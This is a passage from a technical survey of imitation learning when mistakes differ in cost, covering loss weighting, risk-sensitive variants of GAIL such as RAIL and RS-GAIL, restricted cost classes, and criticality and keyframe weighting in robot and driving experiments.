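In a smaller test with linear models and 500 samples from each dataset, the differences between log loss and the cost-sensitive losses on Student Performance and Diabetes were too small to distinguish from noise. A model can also achieve a lower cost while making more mistakes overall. On German Credit, the linear model trained with the hinge-type loss was right 59% of the time, compared with 72% for the one trained with log loss.

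### An imitator weaker than its demonstrator

An imitator with limited capacity faces the same kind of compromise. In the Arbital essay, Christiano expects that most realistic systems will be unable to match a person exactly in any rich domain. Their behavior will then depend on how they approximate an objective they cannot meet.

Suppose a small imitator of our doctor can learn only one of two rules. One is how to abbreviate "daily", which matters in 10% of prescriptions. The other is which of two doses to give a patient who takes an interacting drug, which matters in 0.1%. Whenever the imitator needs the rule it hasn't learned, it picks between two options at random, so its log loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A wrong abbreviation does 1 unit of harm and a wrong dose does 1,000.

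| Rule not learned | Average log loss (nats) | Expected cost | Log loss with dose cases weighted by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | 0.0693 | 0.05 | 0.0693 |
| Dose | 0.0007 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

Ordinary log loss favors learning the abbreviation rule over the dose rule by a factor of 100. Weighting the dose cases by how serious their mistakes are reverses this. A larger imitator could learn both rules, and then the weights would not change which imitator is best.

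Christiano's argument applies most strongly when the demonstrator is a person who has help from AI systems. This "amplified" demonstrator was Christiano's main concern. The essay suggests imitating it because an AI that imitates an unaided person can't be expected to do much better than that person. If each new imitator helps the person whom the next imitator copies, the demonstrator keeps improving, and a model of fixed size must eventually fall behind. With an unaided human demonstrator, larger models and more data may close much of the gap.

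A better measure of similarity might solve the problem for some tasks. In Christiano's block-stacking example, the robot's best option is to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. A Wasserstein distance could treat a slow success as more similar to a quick one than a collapsed pile is. This is plausible for blocks because their positions are easy to compare, but it would be much harder for written answers to questions.

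Another reply is that an imitator trained to predict well will learn every human skill it can learn, and will fail only where it has too little data or approximates ideal prediction badly. That may be true, but those are the failures at issue. In the two-rule example, the imitator can learn the dosing rule, but log loss still favors learning the other one.

Christiano's fallback is to have the system maximize something, either by inferring the person's goals and pursuing them or by seeking high scores from a rater who judges how well its actions reproduce the intended behavior. He calls this sensible but still sees a reason to try to fix direct imitation, because maximization has its own problems.

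jessicat (2016), in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, suggests scoring an imitator more heavily on the aspects of behavior that matter most. For instance, if a person answers questions with numbers, the imitator could learn only the average and spread of the answers. Another option is to add two proper losses together. The sum is still proper, so accurate probabilities still minimize it, but an imitator that falls short has more reason to get the important features right. jessicat warns that it is unclear how safe this is, since an AI that does part of a task differently from a person may be doing it dangerously.

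### What a weight changes

The weights in the two-rule example depend only on the situation. They leave the ideal imitator unchanged, because the doctor's own probabilities minimize the loss in every situation, whatever its weight. They affect only which situations a model with limited capacity fits more closely.

A weight that depends on the demonstrator's action also changes the ideal imitator. Suppose pharmacists write "wrong" on 5% of prescriptions that look a certain way, and an engineer weights those notes by 99. The output that minimizes the weighted log loss is then

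0.05 × 99 / (0.05 × 99 + 0.95) = 84%

This helps a classifier with a 50% threshold, which would now flag the prescription. But an imitator that samples its answers would write "wrong" 84% of the time instead of 5%, so it would no longer be copying the pharmacists.

Neither kind of weight distinguishes between mistakes made at the same point. An imitator that replaces "10" with "10.0" still gets the same penalty as one that replaces it with "100" equally often.

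### Why weights fade in large networks

Weighting has the opposite problem when a model has spare capacity. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a neural network to tell 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs. They weighted the losses on the two categories in ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. The weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs early in training, but made almost no difference after 1,000 passes through the data.

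Byrd and Lipton also compared the networks' answers image by image. They took a majority vote over nine training runs as each model's answer, and on average 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image. Individual runs that differed only in their random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The effect of the weighting also faded when they gave 5% of the training images in each category the wrong label. The network could still fit every label, including the false ones.

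A small calculation shows why this happens. Suppose the training data contain one correct prescription at x = 0 and one wrong prescription at x = 2, and an engineer gives the wrong one a weight of 99. The model's score is a(x − c), where c is the boundary and a is the steepness. Log loss is close to an exponential for examples that the model classifies confidently, so the total is roughly

e^(−ac) + 99 × e^(−a(2 − c))

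For any fixed a, this is lowest at

c = 1 − ln 99 / (2a)

| Steepness a | Boundary without weights | Boundary with a weight of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.98 |

Once the model separates the two examples, making the score steeper always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing a and the boundary drifts back to the halfway point. This is the *maximum-margin* boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples on both sides. It depends on where the examples are but not on their weights.

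Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove this for linear models trained by gradient descent, with weights between 1/M and M. After t steps, the gap between the model's direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times

[ln n + KL(p* ‖ w) + M] / (γ ln t)

Here n is the number of examples, γ is the largest achievable margin, w is the set of weights scaled to sum to 1, and p* is a distribution concentrated on the examples closest to the boundary. The weights affect the size of the bound but not the solution training converges to. They can speed training up if they emphasize examples near the boundary. The bound shrinks only with the logarithm of t, so going from a thousand steps to a million halves it.

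Xu and colleagues prove that when no linear model can separate the data, the weights do have a lasting effect on the part of the solution that comes from the inseparable examples. The small imitator is in this situation because it can't avoid making some mistakes.

For neural networks, they prove that as the penalty on large parameters shrinks toward zero, the margin approaches its maximum whatever weights the training examples are given. The proof assumes that the network separates the training data, that the loss falls exponentially as correct answers become more confident, and that multiplying all the parameters by a positive constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. This last assumption excludes ordinary bias terms. Their experiments used small artificial datasets and a network with five hidden units. Byrd and Lipton tested more realistic networks but did not prove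 anything about the limit.

These results are consistent with the guarantees for cost-sensitive losses, which describe what happens as the expected loss on the whole population approaches its minimum. A large network can drive its loss on a finite training set to almost zero without getting close to that minimum.

### Keeping the effect of costs

One remedy is to stop the score from growing steeper. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the importance weights' effect. Batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network, also preserved some of it, though they could not fully explain why. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect.

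An L2 penalty has a drawback: its strength affects where the boundary goes. In the two-prescription example, a penalty of 0.001a² stops a at about 7.2, which puts the boundary at 0.68. With the same costs, a penalty of 0.1a² puts it at 0.32. Early stopping has a similar drawback, since the length of training then sets the boundary.

Deleting examples can work where weighting fails. Under Elkan's rebalancing theorem, deleting examples is equivalent to giving them smaller weights, but Byrd and Lipton found that this equivalence did not hold in networks that fit their training data. Deleting many images of one category made the network favor the other, and weighting the loss did not undo the imbalance. Deletion changes which examples lie near the boundary, but it also discards data.

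An engineer can also change the loss itself by adding a constant to the logit, the score before its conversion to a probability, so that the score on the costly category must clear an extra margin. Adding ln 99 inside an exponential multiplies the exponential by 99, so the margin's effect fades just as the weight's does, unless something else limits the scale of the scores. Subtracting a fixed constant after training has a similar problem, because the same shift moves the boundary less when the score is steeper.

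*Multiplying* the score by a constant inside the loss has a lasting effect. If the loss on the wrong prescription uses a third of its score, the model has to place that prescription three times as far from the boundary to get the same exponential term. Another option is a loss that falls more slowly than an exponential, such as 1 divided by the score's margin. With that loss, the best boundary satisfies (2 − c) / c = √99 at every steepness.

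| Change to the loss | Boundary when a = 10 | Boundary as a grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 99 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Adding ln 99 to the required margin | 0.77 | 1 |
| Multiplying the costly example's score by ⅓ | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Weight of 99 with a loss of 1 / margin | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Xu and colleagues' theorem requires an exponential tail, so it does not cover the last case. These changes keep the boundary away from the costly example, but the cost ratio alone doesn't determine how far away it should be. The right distance also depends on how likely each kind of mistake is between the two examples, where there are no training data, so an engineer would have to tune it on separate data. Training with either modified loss also no longer minimizes forward KL, so the model's outputs may stop being accurate probabilities.

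### Which case applies to language models

People often continue the same words in different ways, and this variation keeps the log loss above zero in pretraining. Models also rarely fit pretraining data exactly, because the data are so large and varied. Extra weight on tokens where mistakes matter more should therefore keep some effect throughout pretraining, much as weights do for inseparable data in Xu and colleagues' theorem.

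A fine-tuning dataset of a few thousand demonstrations may contain each prompt only once, and a large model that trains on it repeatedly may learn every answer almost perfectly. Giving more weight to the answers where mistakes matter most would then have less and less effect, even though the model could still make serious mistakes on new prompts.

Both conclusions are inferences from theory and from experiments on classifiers. The closest evidence comes from Byrd and Lipton, who fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. The weights' effect faded there too, but with the most extreme weights the results took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Engineers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so an ordinary run would end while the weights still had an effect.

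## Severe failures under GAIL and risk-sensitive versions of it

GAIL's objective permits rare, severe failures, but imitators trained with it don't necessarily have them. In an early test of whether they do, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017, *RAIL*) trained GAIL on five simulated robot tasks, using the same demonstrators and settings as Ho and Ermon. Each task has a true reward that the imitator never sees, and a run's cost is its total reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

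Santara and colleagues sampled 50 runs from each policy and computed the 90th-percentile cost, which 90% of runs do not exceed. They also computed the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which here is the average cost of the worst 10% of runs. The table also includes RAIL, their modified version of GAIL.

| Task | 90th percentile: demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL | CVaR: demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
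| Reacher | 5.9 | 9.6 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| Hopper | −3,755 | −1,758 | −3,746 | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,432 | −2,688 | −3,150 | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −5,403 | −5,314 | −5,404 | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −9,840 | −2,641 | −9,252 | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

On four of the five tasks, GAIL's worst runs had higher costs than the demonstrator's. The exception was Walker, where GAIL's CVaR was better. Santara and colleagues say that GAIL's costs are often more "heavy-tailed", meaning that high-cost runs are more common. They conclude that GAIL is unreliable for uses such as robotic surgery and driving.

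Each CVaR is an average of only about five runs, and the table has no margins of error. Replacing a single run that has a cost of −5,400 with one that has a cost of 0 would change such an average by 1,080, which is more than the gap between GAIL and the demonstrator on Walker.

The gaps on Humanoid and Hopper are larger and also appear at the 90th percentile. But the percentiles show that GAIL's failures were not rare. At least a tenth of its Humanoid runs had a cost of −2,641 or more, while about nine tenths of the demonstrator's had a cost of −9,840 or less. The demonstrator has the longer tail beyond the 90th percentile, with a CVaR 5,248 above that percentile, compared with 1,342 for GAIL.

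HalfCheetah looks more like a tail problem, with gaps of 75 for the demonstrator and 468 for GAIL. But GAIL's worst runs still earned about two thirds as much reward as the demonstrator's worst runs, so they were hardly catastrophic.

### Adding CVaR to GAIL

RAIL adds a penalty for the imitator's worst runs. Let Z be the cost of a run. The CVaR of the worst 10% is

CVaR = minimum over ν of [ ν + 10 × average of max(Z − ν, 0) ]

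The factor of 10 is 1 divided by 0.1, the fraction of runs that count as the worst. Raising ν by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and lowers the second by 10 times that amount, multiplied by the share of runs above ν. The two effects cancel when 10% of runs lie above ν, which makes ν the 90th percentile. The second term is then the average amount by which the worst 10% of runs exceed ν.

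For example, suppose that of 20 runs, 18 have a cost of 10, one has a cost of 50 and one has a cost of 150. The worst 10% are the last two, whose costs average 100. With ν = 10, the formula gives 10 + 10 × (40 + 140) / 20 = 100. It gives 190 with ν = 0 and 125 with ν = 100.

RAIL's full objective is

minimum over π and ν, maximum over D, of GAIL's objective + λ × [ ν + 10 × average of max(Z_D − ν, 0) ]

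Here D is the discriminator, and λ sets how much the worst runs matter. Z_D is the total *learned* cost of a run, with later steps discounted. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The imitator performs a batch of runs, and the algorithm estimates the CVaR term from them.
2. The discriminator changes to raise the objective.
3. The policy changes to lower it.
4. The value of ν also moves to lower it.

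RAIL had a better CVaR than GAIL on all five tasks. On Humanoid, the 90th percentile also improved, from −2,641 to −9,252, so the benefit extended beyond the very worst runs. Some of the benefit may come from tuning, because Santara and colleagues searched for a good λ for each task but left GAIL at its published settings.

### Risk measured on a learned cost

RAIL has no access to the true cost during training. Its "worst" runs are the ones the discriminator assigns the highest cost, and the discriminator is trained only to tell the imitator from the demonstrator.

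GAIL can assign a higher learned cost to driving on an empty verge for 100 steps than to hitting a cyclist in a single step. With an ideal discriminator, a step that only the imitator takes has a learned cost 0.69 higher than one that the imitator and humans take equally often. Ignoring discounting, the run on the verge has a learned cost 69 above that of a normal run of the same length, while the collision adds 0.69. If 10% of runs use the verge and another 1% hit a cyclist, RAIL's worst 10% of runs by learned cost are all harmless runs on the verge.

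The learned cost may be a better guide on the benchmarks than in other tasks. In Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, a fall ends the run. GAIL's cost is negative at every step, so a shorter run tends to have a higher total cost. The true cost also decreases with almost every step that the robot stays upright. Both totals therefore tend to be high when the robot falls early, but in another task the learned cost might not be high for the worst outcome.

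### Matching the demonstrator's worst runs

Lacotte and colleagues prove that closely matching the demonstrator can still leave a large gap in CVaR. They consider the version of GAIL that uses Wasserstein distance, with costs that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. If the learner's and demonstrator's occupancy measures are within δ of each other, their CVaRs for the worst fraction α can differ by at least δ / α.

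For example, suppose that in a one-step task the demonstrator always drives in the center of the lane, and the cost is the distance from the center in meters. One imitator is 1 meter off in 10% of runs, and another is 10 meters off in 1% of runs. Both have a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 from the demonstrator, but the average cost in the worst 1% of runs is 1 for the first imitator and 10 for the second.

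Their method, risk-sensitive GAIL or RS-GAIL, aims for the lowest expected cost with a CVaR no higher than the demonstrator's. Since the true cost is unknown, the method looks for a policy that does well under whatever cost the discriminator chooses:

minimize over π: −H(π) + maximum over c of { [expected cost of π − expected cost of demonstrator] + λ × [CVaR of π − CVaR of demonstrator] − ψ(c) }

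As in GAIL, H(π) rewards randomness in the policy and ψ penalizes some cost functions. Lacotte and colleagues try several values of λ rather than inferring the demonstrator's risk aversion.

RAIL has no term for the demonstrator's CVaR, so it gives extra weight to the imitator's worst runs but not to the demonstrator's. RS-GAIL gives extra weight to both. If the demonstrator sometimes fails, even a perfect copy therefore has a gap under RAIL, but not under RS-GAIL. This could help explain why RAIL's CVaR was better than the demonstrator's on Hopper, though the small sample could also explain it.

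### Tests with added randomness

Lacotte and colleagues used the same GAIL code as Santara and colleagues but did not reproduce GAIL's poor tails. This did not surprise them, because the simulated physics is deterministic and only the policy's random choices make runs differ. They also replaced one of RAIL's published gradient formulas because it appeared to be wrong.

For their own tests, they added randomness by disturbing the actions in two simple tasks, CartPole and Pendulum, and by making the costs random in Hopper and Walker. They trained each method 10 times with 100 demonstrations. The table shows average costs and the CVaR of the worst 30% of runs, with 95% margins of error.

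| Task | Measure | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Average | −333 | −296 ± 12 | −315 ± 3 | −319 ± 3 |
| | CVaR | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | Average | 162 | 907 ± 41 | 1,150 ± 81 | 908 ± 89 |
| | CVaR | 401 | 1,495 ± 46 | 1,527 ± 56 | 1,419 ± 58 |
| Hopper | Average | −6,096 | −5,428 ± 191 | −5,638 ± 220 | −5,622 ± 198 |
| | CVaR | −5,590 | −4,913 ± 231 | −5,141 ± 215 | −5,202 ± 222 |
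| Walker | Average | −7,651 | −6,542 ± 252 | −6,894 ± 241 | −6,921 ± 230 |
| | CVaR | −6,440 | −5,341 ± 352 | −6,012 ± 215 | −6,111 ± 202 |

The clearest evidence that GAIL does especially badly in its worst runs comes from CartPole, where it earned 11% less reward than the demonstrator on average but 63% less in the worst 30% of runs. The shortfall in the worst runs was only slightly larger than the average shortfall on Hopper (12% versus 11%) and Walker (17% versus 14%). On Pendulum, every method did badly on both measures.

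RS-GAIL's CVaR was clearly better than GAIL's on CartPole and Walker, but clearly better than RAIL's only on CartPole. When Lacotte and colleagues counted only the 10 best of the last 100 policies from each training run, RS-GAIL's CVaR was also clearly better than GAIL's on Pendulum and RAIL's on Walker. But choosing those policies requires the true cost, which the designer of an imitator usually doesn't have. Lacotte and colleagues tested the Wasserstein version of RS-GAIL only on CartPole, where its CVaR was −59, and they suspect their networks were too small for it.

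The random costs in Hopper and Walker also favor imitation. Lacotte and colleagues made the costs vary more in situations that the demonstrator rarely visited, because they assumed that a demonstrator avoids risky situations. The tests therefore can't show what happens when a harmful act and a harmless one are equally rare.

### Policies without memory

RAIL and RS-GAIL train policies that choose each action from the current state alone. Such a policy can match the expert's occupancy measure exactly and still have a different tail in its distribution of trajectory costs.

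Suppose a technician works two shifts, each with an optional job that adds 1 unit of radiation. The demonstrator does the job exactly once, equally often in either shift, so the total dose is always 1. An imitator with no memory of the first shift does the job with probability 1/2 in each shift, independently. The occupancy measures are identical, so GAIL's divergence is zero, and the expected dose is 1 for both. But the imitator's total dose is 2 in a quarter of runs, so its CVaR, the average dose over the worst 25% of runs, is 2, while the demonstrator's is 1.

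In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose matching the whole distribution of total reward. If the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most ε, the gap in CVaR is at most ε / α for every fraction α, not just one chosen in advance. They also prove that memory can be essential, since in one three-step task every policy without memory is at least 0.5 away from the demonstrator.

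Their simplest method is behavior cloning with the running total of reward added to the state. The technician's imitator would then do the job in the second shift only if its dose so far was zero. Someone has to supply the true reward, which ordinary imitation leaves out.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the method on 50 small random problems, each with two states, two actions and five steps. With 10,000 demonstrations, its average distance was 0.005, compared with 0.068 for ordinary cloning, which had barely improved since 300 demonstrations. Ordinary cloning, which has no memory, did slightly better when the demonstrator also had none. With 300 states, the distance for both methods was still about 0.17 after 10,000 demonstrations. The simulations did not include GAIL, so they do not test the 2017 result.

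### Restricting the cost functions

RAIL and RS-GAIL still let the discriminator choose almost any cost. A designer can instead limit the choice to a class of costs that reflect what matters, and measure

gap = maximum over c in the class of [ imitator's expected cost − demonstrator's expected cost ]

If the true cost is in the class, the imitator's excess cost can't be larger than the gap.

In the prescription example, suppose the class contains every cost function that assigns 0 to "10 mg daily", between 0 and 1 to the rewording, and between 0 and 1,000 to the overdose.

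| Imitator | Forward KL (nats) | Gap | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rewording, 1% of the time | 0.01005 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B: overdose, 1% of the time | 0.01005 | 10 | 10 |
| C: rewording, 20% of the time | 0.223 | 0.2 | 0 |

The gap correctly ranks B last. The designer had to supply only a ceiling for each kind of mistake, not its exact cost.

Before GAIL, *apprenticeship learning* used restricted classes of cost functions. Ho and Ermon describe two versions, both of which define the cost as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed or its time off the road. Abbeel and Ng allow any weights whose squares sum to at most 1, so the gap is the straight-line distance between the imitator's average features and the demonstrator's. Syed and colleagues require nonnegative weights that sum to 1, so the gap is the largest excess on any single feature. If the imitator exceeds the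 demonstrator by 0.3 on one feature and 0.4 on another, the first gap is 0.5 and the second is 0.4. In both versions, multiplying a feature by 1,000 makes departures on it count for more.

When the imitator acts in the environment during training, the features need to describe only immediate harm. *Of Moments and Matching* shows this with a task in which one wrong action sends the learner off a cliff permanently. Similarly, suppose a car leaves the road at the first of 100 steps in 10% of runs and incurs a cost of 1 for that step and every later one. If the class includes a cost of 1 for each step off the road, the gap is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is the true excess cost. Nobody has to work out the cost-to-go of the first steering error. If the class includes only a cost of 1 for the steering error itself, the gap is 0.1.

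*Of Moments and Matching* also tests a restricted class on a simulated drone that must fly through a forest. The demonstrator passes trees on either side, so a learner that copies the average action flies straight into one, even with DAgger's extra corrections. A learner whose class focuses on avoiding trees, in either direction, gets through the forest. This was a toy problem, and the designers knew the danger beforehand. The paper reports average reward for its larger control experiments, not the results of the worst runs.

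### When the true cost lies outside the class

Suppose imitator D writes the right dose of the wrong drug 5% of the time, and each such mistake costs 1,000. If every cost function in the class assigns 0 to this mistake, the gap is zero but D's expected cost is 50. The gap would stay at zero even if D always wrote the wrong drug. Forward KL is 0.051 nats when D makes the mistake 5% of the time and infinite when D always makes it, so a restricted class can fail to penalize a severe failure that ordinary imitation would penalize heavily.

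A small omission does less damage. If the true cost differs from some cost in the class by at most η at each of T steps, then

excess expected cost ≤ gap + 2ηT

The difference can add at most ηT to the imitator's cost and subtract at most ηT from the demonstrator's, so the extra term in the bound is 2ηT. With 100 steps and η = 0.01, that term is 2. If the class leaves out a mistake with a cost of 1,000, η becomes 1,000 and the term grows to 200,000, which makes the bound useless.

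Ho and Ermon say the main weakness of apprenticeship learning is that it depends on very carefully designed features. Without them, the class of cost functions may contain none that explains the demonstrator's behavior, and the learner may then fail to imitate it. GAIL's flexible discriminator avoids this problem, but it also leaves out the designer's knowledge of which costs matter.

A designer could keep some of both by adding the gap to log loss instead of replacing log loss with it. Training would still penalize D for writing the wrong drug, but no more than for an equally common harmless rewording.

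## Critical moments in robot control and driving

A designer who can't list the serious mistakes in advance may be able to find them by experiment. With a robot, this means disturbing its actions slightly at different moments and recording when the task fails. Ciftci and colleagues based a score called SCRIM (State Criticality Measure) on this idea and used it to weight the demonstrations in behavior cloning.

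### How SCRIM scores a state

The method begins with a policy trained by ordinary behavior cloning, which Ciftci and colleagues then freeze.

1. A second network, the adversary, learns to add a small disturbance to each of the frozen policy's actions. Its reward is −1 if the robot succeeds at the task and 0 otherwise, so it learns to cause failures.
2. A third network, the critic, learns to predict that reward from the state and the disturbed action.
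3. For each state in the demonstrations, the critic rates the demonstrator's action with and without the adversary's disturbance. The difference is the state's score.

If a is the demonstrator's action, Q the critic's prediction and ε the largest disturbance allowed, the score estimates

criticality(s) = [ maximum of Q(s, a + δ) over disturbances δ no larger than ε ] − Q(s, a)

Ignoring discounting, Q is roughly the negative of the probability of success. Suppose that while the gripper lines up with a cube, Q is −0.9 for the demonstrator's action and −0.3 for the worst disturbance, so the score is 0.6. If the worst disturbance during the earlier reach only raises Q from −0.9 to −0.85, the score is 0.05.

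The choice of ε matters because no state looks critical if the disturbances are tiny, and every state does if they are large. To choose it for cube stacking, Ciftci and colleagues added random disturbances at every step. On a scale where each part of an action runs from −1 to 1, the cloned policy's success rate fell from 72% with no disturbance to 24% with disturbances of up to 0.005, and to zero with disturbances of up to 0.02. They set ε at 0.005.

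SCRIM's score resembles the theoretical weight for a mistake, the rise in cost-to-go, but it assumes the worst small mistake rather than the ones the imitator tends to make. It also treats all failures alike, since the adversary earns a reward of 0 whether the robot drops a cube or injures someone. The score therefore measures how easily the task fails, and an engineer who wants it to reflect harm would have to include harm in the adversary's reward.

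Ciftci and colleagues checked the scores by disturbing the robot at only some of its steps. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell.

| Task | Share of steps disturbed | Adversary at high-scoring steps | Adversary at random steps | Random noise at high-scoring steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 5% | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| Turning a faucet | 5% | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Inserting a peg | 30% | 13 | 6 | 0 |
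| Hammering a nail | 10% | 20 | 1 | 3 |

The adversary did at least twice as much damage at high-scoring steps as at random ones, so the scores locate weak points. But random noise at the high-scoring steps did almost no damage. These states are vulnerable to errors in particular directions, and a cloned policy's errors may be in other directions.

### Weighting the demonstrations

Ciftci and colleagues convert the scores into weights that average 1. A state's weight is proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations its score is above the mean, and a lower T makes the weights more unequal. For cube stacking they used T = 1.97, so a state whose score is two standard deviations above the mean counts about 2.8 times as much as one with an average score.

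They compared SCRIM with four other ways of scoring states, choosing T for each method so that the weights were equally uneven. Two were rules of thumb that favored either states close to the object or states with small actions. The other two estimated how much success depends on which of all possible actions is chosen, including ones far from the demonstrator's. The table gives success rates over 100 simulated runs per task.

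| Source of weights | Cubes | Faucet | Peg | Hammer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary cloning) | 68% | 39% | 26% | 61% | 48.5% |
| Closeness to the object | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Smallness of the action | 41% | 21% | 5% | 69% | 34.0% |
| Variance of success across actions | 77% | 44.6% | 10% | 65% | 49.2% |
| Best action compared with average action | 74% | 33% | 10% | 67% | 46.0% |
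| SCRIM | 91% | 47% | 25% | 83% | 61.5% |

The gains of 23 points on cubes and 22 on the hammer are too large to be due to chance in the test runs, but the 8-point gain on the faucet could be. Part of the gains may also come from tuning, since the main results use the best value of ε for both cubes and the faucet. When Ciftci and colleagues tried other values, SCRIM's success rate ranged from 73% to 91% on cubes and from 37% to 47% on the faucet.

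On cube stacking, ordinary cloning tended to make larger errors at states with higher scores, and SCRIM's weights reduced those errors. Ciftci and colleagues conclude that weighting helps only when errors are larger at critical states, which they say is why it didn't help with peg insertion. But because their analysis ranks errors by percentile, it can show that errors at critical states are no larger than elsewhere, not that they are small enough to be harmless. A policy that fails at 74% of peg insertions probably still makes harmful errors somewhere.

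They also tested SCRIM on two tasks with a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0.5, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions, on 70 demonstrations of stacking cubes and 100 of hanging a roll of tape on a hook. In 25 runs of each policy, SCRIM's weights raised the number of successes from 14 to 19 (56% to 76%) on the cubes and from 14 to 22 (56% to 88%) on the tape. Chance could easily explain the improvement on the cubes, but it would rarely produce a gap as large as the one on the tape.

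Computing the scores takes many trials because it requires letting the robot fail. Training the adversary took between 100,000 and a million interactions with the simulator, depending on the task, and 50 to 150 runs on the real arm. Ciftci and colleagues also tried computing scores in a simulated reconstruction of the real cube-stacking task. Weights based on these scores raised the success rate in the simulation from 40% to 66%, but they have not yet tested the resulting policy on the real arm.

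### Why bad weights do worse than none

Giving more weight to states near the object cut average success to 2%, although the rule sounds sensible. The weights average 1, so raising some of them lowers the rest. A gripper stays close to a hammer after picking it up, so this rule puts heavy weight on everything after the grasp and very little on the approach, even though the robot has to reach the hammer before it can swing it.

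A second experiment suggests that the problem is which states the weights neglect, rather than how many. Ciftci and colleagues trained ordinary cloning on a quarter of the demonstrated states. Average success was 47.0% with a random quarter, almost the same as with all the data. It was 2.5% when they chose the quarter mostly for closeness to the object, and 54.0% when they chose it with SCRIM.

Even accurate scores can mislead if the weights become too extreme. A low SCRIM score means that a *small* error in that state does little harm. If training neglects the state, the error there may not stay small. These invented figures show the effect on a robot that has to reach a cube and then grasp it:

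| Weight on the grasp | Reaches the cube | Grasps it after reaching | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 70% | 69% |
| Moderately raised | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| Extreme | 10% | 95% | 10% |

SCRIM still performed well when Ciftci and colleagues varied how uneven the weights were. Its success rate on cubes stayed between 84% and 91%, even when the weighting was roughly equivalent to using only 9% of the states. Performance has been more sensitive to other weights, as the driving experiments show.

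### Keyframes in driving

A car's critical moments often come when the driver has to change what they are doing. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. In the recording, the driver's action changes only in the frame where the light turns green. An imitator that repeats the previous action, like the car in Spencer and colleagues' example that keeps braking, gets only that frame wrong, but it never sets off when it controls the car.

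Suppose a recording has 500 frames. The repeating policy has a squared error of 1 when the light changes and 0 elsewhere, for a total of 1. A second policy responds to the light but has an error of 0.01 in every frame, for a total of 5. Ordinary cloning selects the policy with the lower total, which is the repeating policy that never sets off. If the frame where the light changes gets a weight of 10, the totals become 10 and 5.09, and training selects the policy that responds to the light.

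Wen and colleagues find such *keyframes* automatically. They train a small network to predict each action from earlier actions alone, and put more weight on the frames where its predictions are poor. They tested the method on a dense-traffic benchmark in CARLA, a driving simulator. The table shows the share of test drives that the policies completed with and without access to the car's speed.

| Training method | With speed reading | Without speed reading |
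|---|---|---|
| Current frame only, no weights | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Current and past frames, no weights | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Same frames, keyframe weights | 43.4% | 36.8% |
| Same frames, more weight on rare actions | 20.3% | 14.7% |
| Same frames, more weight where the model errs (boosting) | 3.0% | 10.0% |

Keyframe weights improved policies that took earlier frames as input. But when the car had a speed reading, the weights only raised those policies to the level of one that used no earlier frames. The improvement was more useful without the speed reading, because the policy then had to estimate the car's speed from successive frames.

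Wen and colleagues also compared their method with DAgger. With 120,000 answers from the demonstrator and a reading of the car's speed, DAgger completed 35.2% of drives. It drove faster than the keyframe policy, at 18.5 km/h against 14.9, but had more collisions, 60 against 43.

Two of the weighting schemes in the table did much worse than using no weights. When Wen and colleagues raised the keyframe weights too far, the policy neglected ordinary frames and sometimes couldn't stay in its lane. They also warn that wrongly recorded actions are hard to predict, so the method could give the worst data the most weight.

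Keyframe weights measure how surprising an action is given the actions before it. In traffic, surprising actions often coincide with danger, but not always. A driver turning in an empty car park produces keyframes, but one steering steadily along a cliff road doesn't, even though a small steering error there could be fatal. In Ciftci and colleagues' hammer task, the SCRIM score peaked as the gripper lined up with the handle, just before the grasp, when nothing dramatic seemed to be happening.

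Another option is to give the learner a direct signal about bad outcomes. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, published by the self-driving company Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning on simple rewards. They trained the policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving and report that it was substantially safer and more reliable than policies trained by imitation alone. They grouped test scenarios by how likely a collision was, which is useful because most driving is easy and an overall average can hide poor performance in the hard cases.

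### Rare and difficult behaviors

Engineers sometimes raise the weight of rare behaviors, on the theory that cloning neglects them. In *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) show how this neglect arises. If behavior i makes up a share ρ_i of the data, then

cloning loss = sum over behaviors of ρ_i × (average forward KL on behavior i)

A total loss of L therefore guarantees only that the average divergence on behavior i is at most L / ρ_i. With a total loss of 0.01, the limit is 0.02 for a behavior that makes up half the data and 1 for a behavior that makes up 1% of it.

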